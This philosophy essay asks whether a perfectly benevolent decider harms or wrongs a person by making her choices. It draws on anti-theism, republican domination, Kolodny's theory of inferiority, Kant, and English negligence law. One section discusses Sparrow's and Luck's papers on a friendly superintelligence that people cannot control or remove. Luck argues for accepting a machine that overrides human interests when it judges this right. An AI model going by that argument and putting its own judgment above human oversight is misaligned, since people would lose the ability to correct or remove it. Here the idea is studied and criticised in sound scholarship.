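Thomas Nagel wrote that he hoped there was no God. Kahane (2011), in *Should We Want God to Exist?*, argues that this hope, which he calls anti-theism, is coherent. An anti-theist can accept that God would be perfectly good and still claim that God's existence would be bad, either for the world as a whole or for some of the people in it. The claim about particular people bears directly on whether Ann is harmed.

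Kahane (2018), in *If There is a Hole it is Not God-Shaped*, explains how a perfectly good being could make things worse in some respect. If God exists, he necessarily knows everyone's thoughts, so nobody has complete privacy. If complete privacy is valuable, people lose something good, although God has done nothing wrong. Kahane thinks the loss of independence is deeper. People would owe their existence to God, have a part in a plan that was not their own, and remain in some ways like children forever. He worries about this subordinate position, which he says God's benevolence does not remove.

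Kahane then compares two worlds with nearly the same results. Many people who wish that God existed want immortality and cosmic justice. Both could exist without God, for example if an impersonal law of karma rewarded the good and punished the wicked. Kahane argues that a world with these benefits and no ruler would be better than one that had them because of a ruler. In the notation used for Ann, the results R are the same in both worlds, so the preference depends on *s*, the value of not being subject to a decider.

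The comparison is a useful test, but people who start with different values will reach different verdicts. Many theists consider a relationship with God itself one of the greatest goods, so for them the godless world has worse results. Kahane admits that he can do little to persuade someone who does not value independence. He can point out that people commonly dislike servility even toward a kind master, as when a butler devotes his whole life to serving one. But they may be reacting to the butler's failure to see himself as his master's equal, and Kahane notes that people who regarded themselves as inferior to God would not be making that mistake.

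Klaas Kraay and Chris Dragos argue that a perfectly good God would make up for any such loss. God permits an evil only if it is necessary for a greater good or to prevent a greater evil, so something must outweigh whatever is bad about his existence. Kahane, in *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, replies that this confuses two comparisons. Suppose a world with God and people has a value of 10, and one with God and no people has a value of 5. God does well to create people. But a world with people and no God might have a value of 14. God could not have chosen that world, so his goodness does not guarantee that people are better off with him than without him.

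Unlike God, Ann's decider may be able to resign. If *s* is greater than zero, a decider that never errs about her good would take it into account, and would hand a choice back to her unless it could improve on her own decision by more than *s*. Its decisions would then never leave her worse off on balance, but this would not show that *s* is zero. A decider that could not give up its power would be in the same position as Kahane's God.

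Kahane also suggested in 2011 that some people value independence so deeply that God's existence would rob their lives of meaning. Penner (2015), in *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument*, builds an argument from this suggestion and then rejects it on the grounds that people are often wrong about what would make their lives meaningful. Some people, for example, achieve an ambition and find it empty. A person might therefore rationally hope, given her beliefs, that God does not exist, even though God's existence would not actually deprive her of a meaningful life. Penner adds that people could still be highly independent if God existed, and that it is an open question whether complete independence would be better than subordination to a perfect being.

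Penner's first point is also a reason not to treat Ann's feelings as proof, because even if she believes that having a decider would ruin her life, she may be mistaken. His second point is less effective against Kahane, who compares the difference to that between a free person and an indentured servant with plenty of options. Being under someone else's authority could still be bad for a person who has many options. But the comparison doesn't show that it is bad in itself, because indentured servants have masters who can exploit them.

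### The pets of a friendly superintelligence

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if computers took control, people might be lucky enough to become their pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster however kind the computers were. He is responding to researchers who worry that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, might destroy humanity, and hope to prevent this by making it "friendly", meaning that it cares about human welfare.

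Sparrow applies Pettit's account of domination to superintelligence. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices and would be clever enough to defeat any attempt to control it, so people would live as they liked only because it let them. He compares them to the pets of kind owners, which "are still pets" because even those with the run of the house have it only as long as their owners allow it.

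Sparrow thinks a government is compatible with its citizens' liberty only if it has to justify its decisions to them and they can overthrow it when it fails to convince them. A friendly superintelligence might ask people what they wanted, listen to their reasons and carry out their wishes, but by this standard they would not be free, because they could not remove it.

Some researchers want a guarantee that the machine will never turn against humanity. Sparrow distinguishes a machine that never wants to harm people from one designed so that it cannot want to. He thinks the first would still dominate humanity, because it could harm people if it wanted to, and that only the second would preserve human freedom. The first machine corresponds to the principled decider and the second to the incorruptible one.

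Sparrow's explanation of why only one of the two machines dominates is incomplete, because both would succeed in harming people if they wanted to. He needs the stronger reading of power, on which a dominator must also be capable of wanting or trying to do harm. But on that reading, his argument no longer applies to a perfectly benevolent decider that could not choose badly, at least with regard to harmful interference.

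Sparrow doubts that designers could be sure of imposing such limits on a superintelligence, and he notes that a machine with fixed motives might have a fixed and mistaken idea of what is good for people. Ann's story stipulates that neither problem arises. Sparrow also finds it unclear whether something that cannot form certain desires is an agent, and so whether it is intelligent. But on Pettit's definition only agents can dominate, so a machine that is not an agent cannot dominate anyone. Sparrow's doubt about agency may show that nobody could build an incorruptible superintelligence, but it is no reason to think that living under one would make people unfree.

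Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, also thinks the doubt is overstated. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and they are still agents. God, as philosophers usually conceive of him, cannot have immoral or irrational desires, yet few theists deny that he is an agent. A superintelligence might likewise be an agent even if it could not want anything unfriendly.

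### Luck's case for accepting domination

Luck's larger argument also compares a friendly superintelligence with God. If people should not want the superintelligence to exist because it would dominate them, they should not want God to exist either, since God would have even more power over them. Anyone who would welcome God's existence must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. But the comparison should not persuade people who share Nagel's hope, which Luck had earlier helped to defend in *Should We Want God Not to Exist?* (2012), or who agree with Alimi that God's rule would be unjust.

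Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be free, at least if that means being as free as possible, and supports this with two imagined futures. In the first, people build a friendly superintelligence that cannot act against their interests. The technologies they create with it make them decadent and fearful. To protect their luxury, they attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one, and end up destroying or dominating all other sentient life. The second future begins the same way, except that the superintelligence can act against human interests when that is appropriate, and it prevents the attack.

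Luck judges the future with the dominating machine to be better, while admitting that it is not better for humanity's own interests at the time. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom instead of maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so.

Most people would probably agree with Luck about which future is better. But the two futures have very different results, so comparing them cannot show that domination is harmless when the results are the same. A closer test would compare two futures in which people abandon the attack of their own accord, but a machine is ready to stop them in only one. If nobody could know beforehand that they would abandon it, the machine would be valuable as insurance. That would be a reason to accept the machine's power, but it would not show that the power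 does not harm the people under it.

The example also involves harm to others. The machine restrains people to protect the aliens, much as the police restrain a violent man to protect his neighbours. Ann's decider overrules her for her own good, so someone could approve of the machine and still object to the decider.

Luck makes two claims that need different support. The first is that the value of interfering must be weighed against how bad it is to compromise people's freedom. The second is that if a friendly superintelligence would be bad, the loss of freedom would not be what made it bad, provided the machine was the right kind of agent. The imagined futures support the first claim, which treats lost freedom as bad. They do not support the second, stronger claim, because losing freedom can still be bad when the benefits outweigh it.

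Sparrow can accept the weaker claim, since he allows that people might in some circumstances be right to become a machine's pets. He insists only that they would be giving up their freedom in exchange for the benefits. The remaining disagreement is about how bad that loss is and what would outweigh it. We can conclude only from the two futures that preventing the destruction of all other sentient life would.

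### Parents and children

Luck cites Gheaus's work on parents to support the view that some domination is permissible. Gheaus defends that view, but she also thinks permissible domination is regrettable. Parents make many small decisions about a child's day, often with no time to think, and they cannot have a close relationship with the child under constant monitoring. The discretion that makes this closeness possible also lets them set back the child's interests without being held to account. Gheaus concludes that children have an interest in living with people who have some dominating power over them, but not in having those people use it.

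Gheaus regrets this domination because it would be better to have the closeness without it. She wants to reduce it as far as possible, for example by ending parents' right to shut other caring adults out of a child's life when doing so does not serve the child. If care at home failed, the child could turn to one of those adults. She even thinks that republicans should be willing to give up some of children's other interests to make their upbringing less dominating. That would make no sense if domination stopped being bad once it was justified.

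Gheaus's argument is about fallible parents, however, and she regrets their ability to act against a child's interests with impunity. She writes that a parent who maximised a child's interests would be ideal on republican grounds, because only such a parent's power would be fully justified. She would therefore have little to regret about an incorruptible parent. But she applies this standard to children because they lack the authority to decide how others may exercise power over them, and Ann, as an adult, has that authority. If Ann loses anything under an incorruptible decider, it must be because she has no say over a power that cannot hurt her, or because she stands below its holder, a position Kahane compares to a permanent childhood.

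## Inferiority: being ranked below the one who decides

Kahane worried that people would remain subordinate to God however well God treated them. Some philosophers think this subordination is people's main objection to having a master. On their view, Ann's complaint is that someone else ranks above her, not that her decider might do something to her.

Niko Kolodny gives the fullest defence of this idea in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He argues that every person has a claim against standing below another person in a social hierarchy. A claim in his sense gives other people an especially weighty reason to do something, and usually entitles the claimant to complain if they don't. He suggests that the human dislike of inferiority is a legacy of pecking orders among other social animals.

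### An argument by elimination

In a 2024 introduction to *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny says that the book takes familiar political ideas, such as that discrimination is objectionable or that officials should not be corrupt, and argues that the claims philosophers usually rely on cannot fully explain them. Wilson (2024), in a review also titled *The Pecking Order*, explains that these claims are of two kinds. Claims to improvement are claims on others to make one's situation better, for example by providing material goods or physical safety. Claims against invasion are claims on others to keep off one's body and perhaps one's property.

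Kolodny's main example is the state:

1. People have a complaint about being subject to a state, even a just one, and the state has to answer it.
2. This is not a claim to improvement, because people would still have the complaint against an ideal state that had met every such claim.
3. It is not a claim against invasion, because an ideal state would mostly use force only as justified defence, and people would still have the complaint if it used no force at all.
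4. What remains to complain about is that some people are above others.
5. So people have a claim against inferiority, which is distinct from the other two kinds.

The argument also applies to Ann if her decider is human. Suppose he is a man called Victor, who lets her make her own choices but could overrule any of them. Removing him would not improve her work, home or health, and he never touches her body or her property. If Ann still has a complaint, Kolodny's reasoning suggests it is about Victor's position above her.

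An argument by elimination depends on a complete list of alternatives, and domination is an obvious one to add. Kolodny considers it separately. He thinks that republicans have conflated claims against invasion with claims against inferiority, and that nothing distinctive remains once the two are separated. Someone could also reject the first step. Sharp (2023) notes in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* that Kolodny recognises this option, which is to become more sceptical about the familiar ideas. That is much easier in Ann's case than in the case of discrimination, because people have firm convictions about discrimination from having seen it, and nobody has seen a perfectly benevolent decider.

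### Power, authority and regard

Kolodny's hierarchies consist of inequalities in power, authority and regard. Authority is power that has become habitual, so that people generally do as the person who has it says. A person has more regard than another when others show him more respect and courtesy and are readier to serve his interests, although he has done nothing to merit it.

Power can be unequal in two ways. A master has power *over* his slave. A member of a high caste may have no power over a particular member of a low caste, but he has more power *in comparison with* him, because he can do more to affect everyone else. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025) gives two examples of inferiority without domination. In the first, many drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers and none give lifts to black ones. A driver who refuses someone a lift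 does not seem to interfere with her choice, but white people still have a power that black people lack. In the second, a law punishes assaults on white people more severely, although it deters assaults on black and white people equally well. Black people are no less safe under this law, but it shows them less regard.

Victor has power over Ann in every version of her story. He also has authority if she habitually does what he tells her, and greater regard if her neighbours start asking for his opinion instead of hers.

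For Kolodny, such an inequality becomes inferiority only when the people involved relate to each other through it. Pettit lists the ways this can happen. The stronger person may use his power, or he may endorse it, for example by welcoming it or accepting gifts meant to placate him. Or the weaker person may submit, which includes feeling grateful to him for not using his power. If Ann thanks Victor for letting her pick her own flat, her gratitude helps make her his inferior.

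### What makes a ranking tolerable

People accept many inequalities of power without feeling demeaned. Kolodny explains this by "tempering factors", which make an inequality less objectionable or unobjectionable. The table applies the main ones to Victor. The flight attendant and teacher examples come from Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (2025).

| Tempering factor | Ordinary example | Does it temper Victor's power over Ann? |
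|---|---|---|
| It is episodic | A chance meeting in which one person has the upper hand | No, because the arrangement lasts for life |
| It is limited to one setting | A flight attendant's authority over passengers | No, because it follows Ann from home to work |
| It is limited in content | A teacher's authority over students | Hardly, because it covers her job, home, money and medical care |
| The weaker person can escape it | A job that an employee can easily leave | Only if Ann can dismiss Victor at little cost |
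| The two are equals in another relationship | A manager and an employee with equal votes as citizens | Perhaps a little, if Ann and Victor are equal citizens |

The last factor is weak here, because an equal vote every few years does little to offset Victor's power to decide how Ann spends her wages. Escape matters much more, because if Ann could dismiss Victor tomorrow without losing anything, Kolodny would have little reason to call her his inferior.

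Benevolence is not in the table. It matters, if at all, through further factors that Kolodny proposes for power that nobody can limit in these ways, such as the state's. Impersonal reasons must justify the power, and officials must use it only to serve those reasons, with no more discretion than the reasons require. Their decisions must also apply to themselves. Citizens must have equal influence over how officials use the power and be able to hold them to account.

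Victor uses his power only for the purpose that justifies it, so he does well on the condition about discretion. But his decisions bind Ann and not himself, she has no influence over them, and she cannot hold him accountable. Kolodny leaves open whether a state needs to satisfy every condition, and even whether it needs equal influence. So on Kolodny's account, Victor's goodness may reduce Ann's inferiority but would probably not make her his equal.

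### Equality as part of a good relationship

Elizabeth Anderson and Samuel Scheffler also object to hierarchy, but they emphasise the value of equality. Anderson thinks egalitarians should aim for a community whose members relate as equals. Scheffler calls equality an ideal for certain kinds of relationships. If equality matters because it is part of relationships that are good to have, then Ann's situation is bad for her because she lacks such a relationship.

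Viehoff (2019) argues in *Power and Equality* that philosophers who hold this view have two models in mind, a society without castes and a friendship between equals. The models lead to opposite verdicts about Victor.

To explain what is wrong with caste, Viehoff compares two societies. In one, doctors on duty may park where others may not, and everyone must get out of the way when the doctors turn on their flashing lights. In the other, lords have the same privileges for their carriages. Only the lords are social superiors, because their privileges are based on the view that lords matter more than commoners. The doctors have their privileges for everyone's benefit, and everyone's interests count equally in justifying them. Viehoff concludes that unequal power does not make anyone inferior if the society's justification for it treats people as equally important.

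He supports this with the case of a nomadic tribe in conflict with another over hunting grounds. One member happens to meet someone from the other tribe, and they negotiate rules that will bind both tribes for years. She has far more power than her fellows, who cannot easily leave the tribe, but she is not their social superior. Kolodny had argued that representatives are not superior to the people they represent because they act as their agents. Viehoff replies that neither he nor even his constituency controlled his member of parliament, who was still not his superior. He thinks a better explanation is that representatives hold their power for the sake of the people they represent.

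If Viehoff is right, a perfectly benevolent decider need not be Ann's superior. Victor holds his power entirely for her sake, so as long as their society sees it that way, he is more like the doctor than the lord. This is a serious challenge to Kolodny, but the cases don't quite prove Viehoff's view. The doctor clears a road for a few minutes and the negotiator makes her decision once, so Kolodny could say that their power is episodic, while Victor's continues every day. A better test would be a benevolent guardian with broad and permanent power over a competent adult, but people's intuitions about that case are themselves in dispute.

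In the friendship model, ideal friendship requires friends to share power equally, even when one of them has a good justification for deciding alone. Viehoff imagines someone who insists on choosing where she and her friend go on holiday because she has better taste. Even if her taste is better, their friendship falls short of the ideal. By this standard, Ann cannot have a fully equal friendship with Victor, however good his decisions are.

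This supports the intrinsic-harm view, because objective lists commonly include friendship. But the harm may be small. Ann can still have equal friendships with other people, just as two servants of the same master can be equals. If she and Victor would never have been friends anyway, she does not suffer this harm.

Kolodny rejects the relational view for a similar reason. He thinks people have claims against inferiority even to people with whom they will never have a valuable relationship. Wilson replies that strangers can still owe one another relations of civic equality, partly because such relations assure each person that the others will not try to subordinate her. That reason has less force for Ann, who can be certain that Victor will never mistreat her.

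The two models also differ on whether a justified inequality leaves anything to regret. Viehoff thinks equality is only a baseline in the caste model, so a good reason for giving someone more power cancels the reason for equality. Among friends, equality is an ideal in its own right, so a good reason for inequality only outweighs the reason for equality, and something of value is still missing. A justified inequality can therefore be a *pro tanto* harm only if equality is an ideal.

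### One ruler for everyone, and two people who rule each other

Inferiority and domination usually occur together, but two imaginary cases separate them.

Suppose that everyone in Ann's town has the same nonhuman decider, such as God or the friendly superintelligence that Sparrow discusses. It has the same power over each of them, so nobody ranks below a neighbour. According to Kolodny, nobody ranks below the decider either, because only natural individuals can be one another's superiors and inferiors. He thinks it is "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective. The townspeople therefore have no complaint of inferiority, although the decider still dominates them by Pettit's standard if it can interfere at will.

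Anyone who agrees with Kahane or Sparrow that these people have lost something needs another explanation. Kolodny allows that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable even when its holder is not a superior, but he considers inferiority the clearer complaint. He could instead drop the requirement that the superior be a natural individual, since ranking a person below a single mind that she obeys and thanks is less odd than ranking her below a committee. He would then have to explain why a concern he traces to ranking among social animals should extend to something outside the group.

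Now suppose that only Ann has the non-human decider. Her neighbours manage their own money, bargain with employers and choose their landlords, so they have more power than she does, and they may treat her like a child. She now ranks below her neighbours, though still not below her decider. But she controls as much of her life as she did when everyone had the same decider. If her complaint is about losing her decisions, it should not depend on how many other people have lost theirs.

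In the other case, two people have equal power over each other. Andreas Schmidt argues in *Domination without Inequality?* (2018) that people can dominate each other even if neither is more powerful, and he applies this to private gun ownership. Two armed neighbours may each be able to shoot the other at will. The example works best if whoever shoots first faces no retaliation, because on Pettit's definition the risk of return fire would reduce the domination.

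Suppose Ann and her friend Ben are both perfectly benevolent and never wrong about what is good for each other. Ben decides where Ann works, where she lives and what she spends, and she decides the same things for him. Neither is above the other, so under Kolodny's theory neither can complain of inferiority. But Ann still does not run her own life, and many people would think she has given up something important.

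Comparing Ben with Victor helps show how much rank contributes. Ann controls equally little of her life under either of them, and the results are equally good. Someone who finds the arrangement with Victor worse may be responding to his superior rank. But if they also object to the arrangement with Ben, inferiority cannot be their whole objection. Domination might explain the rest, or running one's own life might be good in itself.

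### Whether inferiority depends on attitudes

In his 2026 paper, Pettit objects that Kolodny makes subordination depend too much on what people think and feel. If inferiority requires the stronger person to use or endorse his power, or the weaker person to submit, then either of them could end it by changing their attitude. A thoroughly kind Torvald who regretted his legal power over Nora would have ended her subordination without any change in the law. Pettit also finds it surprising that, on this view, the weaker person may be partly to blame for her continued subordination if she could end it by defying or ignoring the stronger one.

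Kolodny could reply by drawing on a 2014 passage that Viehoff quotes. In it, Kolodny says that greater power makes someone a superior unless he is "resolutely disposed to refrain" from using it and regards his restraint as something others are entitled to. A Torvald who indulges Nora because he is fond of her does not meet this condition. He would have to leave her alone because he recognised her right to be left alone.

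Victor does not meet it either. He leaves Ann's choices alone when he judges them good for her and would step in otherwise, so his restraint does not depend on her being entitled to choose. He is her superior on the 2014 wording even if he never acts, and on the later wording if he welcomes his power. He arguably does welcome it if he could give it up but keeps it because he thinks it is useful to her.

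It is less clear what Kolodny should say if Ann has never heard of Victor. Pettit takes him to require that the weaker person notice the inequality in some way. But according to Valliere's *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, Kolodny thinks inferiority can be objectionable even when nobody knows about it. If people discovered such a relationship, some of them would complain about the position they had been in before they knew. This suggests that Victor could make Ann his inferior by secretly arranging her life.

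Pettit's objection is strongest when Victor does not use his power or welcome it, and Ann does not know that it exists. Icardi discusses a similar case from Kramer, in which a gentle giant could overpower a whole community but has no wish to, and goes to live on a nearby hill. Republicans generally think he dominates the community, but Kolodny thinks its members are not his inferiors. This counts against Kolodny's view if the mere existence of such a power seems bad, and in its favour if nothing seems wrong until the giant comes down from his hill.

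### Why being below should matter

Sharp complains that Kolodny never explains why inferiority is bad. Claims to improvement rest on familiar interests, such as the interest in a flourishing life, but Kolodny names no interest that supports claims against inferiority. Sharp also asks why being under someone's power and receiving less respect than others should count as the same kind of complaint, and why the same factors should temper both.

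Kolodny doubts that the claim can be explained by anything more basic, such as the damage hierarchies do to people's self-respect or their ability to act. He calls the case for it "ultimately cumulative," meaning that readers should accept the claim because it makes sense of so many convictions they already hold. This is a reasonable way to defend a basic moral principle, since every justification has to stop somewhere. But the convictions he relies on are mostly about discrimination, corruption and unaccountable government, where the people on top often misuse their position. They give less support to the claim when the decider is perfectly benevolent.

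The missing explanation also affects what kind of complaint Ann has. If she has a claim against inferiority, she is entitled to object to Victor's position, and he may wrong her by occupying it. But unless his position sets back one of her interests, it does not follow that her life goes worse.

A related objection, which critics of egalitarianism call levelling down, is that removing a hierarchy may benefit nobody. When Ann alone has a non-human decider, she ranks below her neighbours. Putting them under the decider too would end this inequality, but Ann would control no more of her life than before and her neighbours would control less of theirs. If inferiority is bad in itself, this change is an improvement in one respect, even though it is hard to say who benefits.

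Kolodny holds that an objection to a social structure must ultimately be one that some individual has on her own behalf. He can therefore answer that the change removes a complaint of Ann's, without claiming that equality is good even when it is good for no one. He can add that the change may still be wrong overall, because the neighbours lose so much.

This answer does not settle whether Ann is better off. If she is not, the ranking wronged her without harming her. If she is, Kolodny has to explain why her claim is not just another claim to improvement, because if it were, his argument by elimination would fail. He could say that claims to improvement concern how well a person does in absolute terms, while inferiority concerns how she stands compared with others, and that both affect how well her life goes. That would make *s* greater than zero for Ann under Victor. But it adds a premise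 about well-being that his political examples do not establish, and hedonists will reject it if Ann does not mind her rank.

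## A right to decide for oneself, and wrongs that leave no one worse off

Kolodny's theory leaves it possible that Ann's position wrongs her without making her life worse. Kantian philosophers can accept this as the right description of her case. They think other people owe it to Ann to let her make her own choices, so someone who makes them for her breaches a duty, however well she does as a result. Since people can waive their rights, the clearest test is the version in which Ann misread the form that created the arrangement and so never really agreed to it.

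### Kant on being one's own master

In *The Science of Right*, Kant defines freedom as independence from another person's compulsory will. He calls it the one right that people have from birth, simply as human beings, provided that each person's freedom can coexist with everyone else's under a universal law. The right includes an innate equality, meaning that others cannot bind a person to more than she could bind them to in return. It also makes each person her own master, or *sui juris*, a Roman legal term for someone under nobody else's legal authority.

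People can be equals without being their own masters. If Ann and her friend Ben run each other's lives and neither agreed to it, they are still equals, because they bind each other to the same extent, but neither is his or her own master. Kant's right can therefore explain a complaint that Kolodny's theory cannot.

In *On the Relationship of Theory to Practice in Political Right*, Kant considers a benevolent ruler who governs his subjects as a father governs his children. They depend on his judgment about what will make them happy and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism", because it suspends the subjects' freedom and leaves them without any rights.

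Kant's objection in the passage is that the subjects have no rights, rather than that a ruler's judgment or kindness can fail. He adds that people capable of having rights need a different kind of government even if the ruler is benevolent. Ann's decider removes the risk of bad judgment or unkindness, but the objection still applies. When the decider lets Ann pick a flat, she has its permission to live there, but no claim that it must respect.

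Scholars disagree about what the innate right protects. In *Innate right in Kant*, Flikschuh criticises an influential reading of it as a right to freedom of choice and action. She thinks this reading confuses Kant's idea with the liberal idea of freedom from interference. According to *Two Conceptions of Freedom in Kant's Political Philosophy* (2025), Kant uses "external freedom" both for the outward exercise of choice and for the independence that the innate right protects. Ann can have the first without the second when her decider only stands by. Nothing obstructs her choices, but she is not independent if the decider is entitled to overrule them.

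### The nap in your bed

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives an example of a wrong without a harm. He imagines letting himself into your house while you are out, without damaging the lock, and taking a nap in your bed. He brings his own sheets and wears a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas. He leaves no trace, and you never find out. Ripstein is arguing against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the view that society may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. He thinks the law should forbid the nap even though it harms nobody.

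The example can be turned into an argument about Ann:

1. The stranger wrongs you by napping in your bed.
2. The nap does not make your life go worse in any respect.
3. So one person can wrong another without harming her.
4. The nap wrongs you because the stranger uses, without your permission, something that is yours to control.
5. Ann's work, home and body are hers to control, and the decider makes choices about them without her permission.
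6. So the decider wrongs Ann, even if it does not harm her.

A sceptic about the first premise might say that the stranger only breaks a useful rule. Most intruders steal things or frighten people, and the police could not enforce a rule that made exceptions for careful ones. This explains well why the law forbids the nap, but it explains less well why you in particular would have a complaint if you found out, or why the stranger would owe you an apology.

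Ripstein supports the second premise by comparing the nap with one that you had allowed. The permitted nap would plainly be harmless, and he doesn't see how the lack of permission could make it harmful when the effects are the same. This is convincing if all harms are effects. But someone who thinks that control over one's home is part of a good life will say that the uninvited nap takes away that control. The example therefore can't show whether you have suffered a wrong and no harm, or a wrong and a very small harm.

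The fifth premise is plausible for only some of what the decider does. If it spends Ann's wages on a flat she did not choose, it uses her money, much as the stranger uses your bed. If it has a doctor treat her without asking, it intrudes on her body, which most people would consider far worse than the stranger's nap. But if it persuades a hospital not to offer her a job, it settles where she will work without using anything of hers, because the job was the hospital's to give. A right modelled on the trespass therefore protects her against many of the decider's choices, but not all.

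The model's answer is also mixed when the decider never acts. A neighbour who keeps your spare key and never uses it has not trespassed. But if the law allowed him to come in whenever he thought it would be good for you, the house would no longer be fully yours, even if he stayed away. Similarly, Ann has no complaint about a decider that is merely able to overrule her, but she does if other people recognise its decision as final. Under Pettit's theory, both deciders dominate her.

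### The person as a sovereign state

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), compares a competent adult with a sovereign state. A person has authority over her own domain, which includes her body, her privacy and the choices that mainly affect her, as a state has authority over its territory. Foreign soldiers who cross a corner of a neutral country at night violate its sovereignty even if they do no damage. Feinberg thinks that even a small intrusion into a person's domain is a violation in the same way.

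Sovereignty in this sense does not depend on good government, so a well-run country may not annex its neighbour just because the neighbour manages its economy badly. Feinberg likewise holds that a person's right to decide takes precedence over her own good. If he is right, the decider does not gain authority over Ann by having better judgment.

In *Ripstein on Private Authority*, Gardner doubts that the comparison with states is a good guide to personal life. He calls the language of sovereignty "somewhat inflationary" and asks whether a person relates to her limbs or her apartment as a state does to its institutions or territory. He also warns that even if nobody else is in charge of a person, she may not be in charge of herself either. Ripstein can grant this, since he is concerned only with what other people may do to her. In *Property and Sovereignty*, Ripstein himself argues that treating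 ownership and sovereignty as models for each other causes confusion.

Another difficulty is that people usually defend a state's sovereignty by pointing to what it does for the inhabitants, who can live under their own institutions. Annexing an uninhabited state would wrong no one. If this defence is right, the rights of states depend on the interests of persons, and Feinberg's comparison cannot explain why persons have rights apart from their interests. The comparison does make clear that such a right would set a boundary that others may not cross merely because they would do some good on the other side.

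### An interest in having the last word

In *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), David Owens argues that people have an interest in having the authority to decide for its own sake. Suppose a friend promises to drive you to the station. You may want the lift, and you may want to know whether he is coming. Owens thinks the promise also gives you the authority to hold him to it or release him just by saying so, and that this authority can be good for you even if you care about neither the lift nor the information. You have similar authority over your house, where someone who would otherwise be trespassing becomes a visitor if you let them in.

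If Owens is right, Ann's right to decide has a point even when the decider would choose as well as she would. But someone can breach a right without setting back the interest that explains it. The stranger who napped in your bed ignored your authority without taking it away. He wronged you by not asking, because you were still the only person who could have permitted the nap. Owens calls a wrong that damages no interest a "bare wronging", and on his account the nap could be one.

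The case is different if Ann loses the authority itself, so that she no longer determines what anyone may do with her money or her body. If authority is good for her, this loss makes her life worse, and *s*, the value for her of not being subject to a decider, is greater than zero. But an arrangement she never agreed to may not be able to take away her moral authority, just as a law permitting slavery cannot cancel a slave's moral right to be free. Then an imposed decider would wrong Ann repeatedly without setting back her interest in authority, whereas a voluntary handover would set it back. Owens's defender could avoid this odd result by saying that the interest is in authority that other people recognise, which an imposed decider does take away.

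David Enoch distinguishes two kinds of autonomy in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). Autonomy as sovereignty means having the last word on matters that are one's own. Autonomy as non-alienation means living in a way that fits one's own deepest commitments. Suppose a doctor withholds blood from an unconscious patient because the patient's religious beliefs forbid transfusions. The patient doesn't decide anything, but her treatment fits her commitments. Someone who drifts into a career he despises has had the last word but is still alienated from his life.

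A perfectly benevolent decider can often protect Ann from alienation, because it knows what she cares about and can choose the job, town and treatment that fit her values. But it cannot give her the last word while keeping it for itself. Much of the usual praise of autonomy is about living by one's own values, which is no reason to object to such a decider. Anyone who thinks Ann has lost something needs to show that sovereignty is valuable in itself.

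One way to show this is to consider someone deeply committed to running her own life, because any decider will alienate her, whatever it chooses. But this argument implies that a person without that commitment loses nothing when someone else decides for her, as desire theories of well-being also imply. Enoch's distinction does not show that sovereignty belongs on an objective list of things that are good for everyone.

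The legal philosopher Joseph Raz connects the right to a harm more directly. As Tahzib notes in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, Raz holds that we can harm someone by denying her what is due to her, even if she ends up no worse off than before. He applies this to governments that fail to provide people with valuable options, and he bases their duty on people's interest in living autonomously. If Ann has such an interest and her right to decide rests on it, violating the right would harm her on Raz's account. But whether she has that interest is in dispute. If she doesn't, saying that she was denied what was due to her only repeats that she was wronged.

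### Lost control in the courts

English law treats some acts as wrongs even if they cause no damage. A landowner can sue a trespasser who damaged nothing, though she may receive only a token sum. But in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant's carelessness caused her damage. So when a doctor carelessly deprives a patient of a decision, courts have had to rule on whether losing the decision is itself damage.

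In *Chester v. Afshar* (2004), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the case of Carole Chester, a journalist with severe back pain. She asked her surgeon, Fari Afshar, about the risks of an operation, and he replied that he had not crippled anybody yet. He did not mention a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage. He operated with proper skill three days later, but the nerve damage occurred and left her partially paralysed. The trial judge found that, if properly warned, she would have postponed the operation and sought other opinions. He could not say whether she would eventually have had the operation, but the risk would have been the same if she had.

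Chester won by three votes to two. Lord Hope accepted that Afshar's silence had not increased the risk, but thought the duty to warn would mean little if the law gave no remedy to patients who could not honestly say they would have refused surgery. Lord Steyn thought a "narrow and modest departure" from the usual rules of causation could vindicate Chester's autonomy and dignity. He quoted the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that autonomy allows people to lead their lives rather than be led along them.

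In dissent, Lord Hoffmann compared Chester to someone who says she would have gone to a different casino had she known the odds at roulette. He accepted that failing to warn her might be an "affront to her personality" and saw a case for a modest payment, but thought the sum too hard to fix and the litigation too expensive. Lord Bingham called the right to a warning important, but did not think surgeons should pay potentially very large damages for a violation that had not been shown to worsen the patient's physical condition.

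The ruling protects the right to decide without treating its loss as damage. Chester's compensation was for nerve injury. Had the operation gone well, as it does for about 98 or 99 patients in 100, she would have lost the same chance to decide but had no injury to claim for. In *Correia v University Hospital of North Staffordshire NHS Trust*, the Court of Appeal later declined to extend this reasoning. A surgeon had negligently left out the third stage of an operation, but according to the New Law Journal's *Negligence* (2017), the court held that this omission was not intimately connected to the duty to warn.

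The clearest example of a court awarding damages for lost control is *Rees v Darlington Memorial Hospital NHS Trust* (2003). Karina Rees had a severe visual disability and wanted to be sterilised because she felt unable to carry out the ordinary duties of a mother. A hospital consultant performed the operation negligently, and she had a healthy son. Following its earlier decision in *McFarlane v Tayside Health Board*, the House of Lords refused to award her any of the costs of raising him. By four votes to three, it instead awarded her a fixed sum of £15,000, which Lord Bingham said should be added to any award for the pregnancy and birth.

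The judges in the majority disagreed about what the money was for. Lord Bingham said that a mother in this position had lost the opportunity to live her life as she had wished and planned, but he regarded the sum as "some measure of recognition of the wrong done", not as compensation. Lord Millett described it as compensation for an injury to the parents' autonomy, the denial of their right to limit the size of their family. Their disagreement is close to the one about Ann, since it is over whether the money marks a wrong or makes up for a loss.

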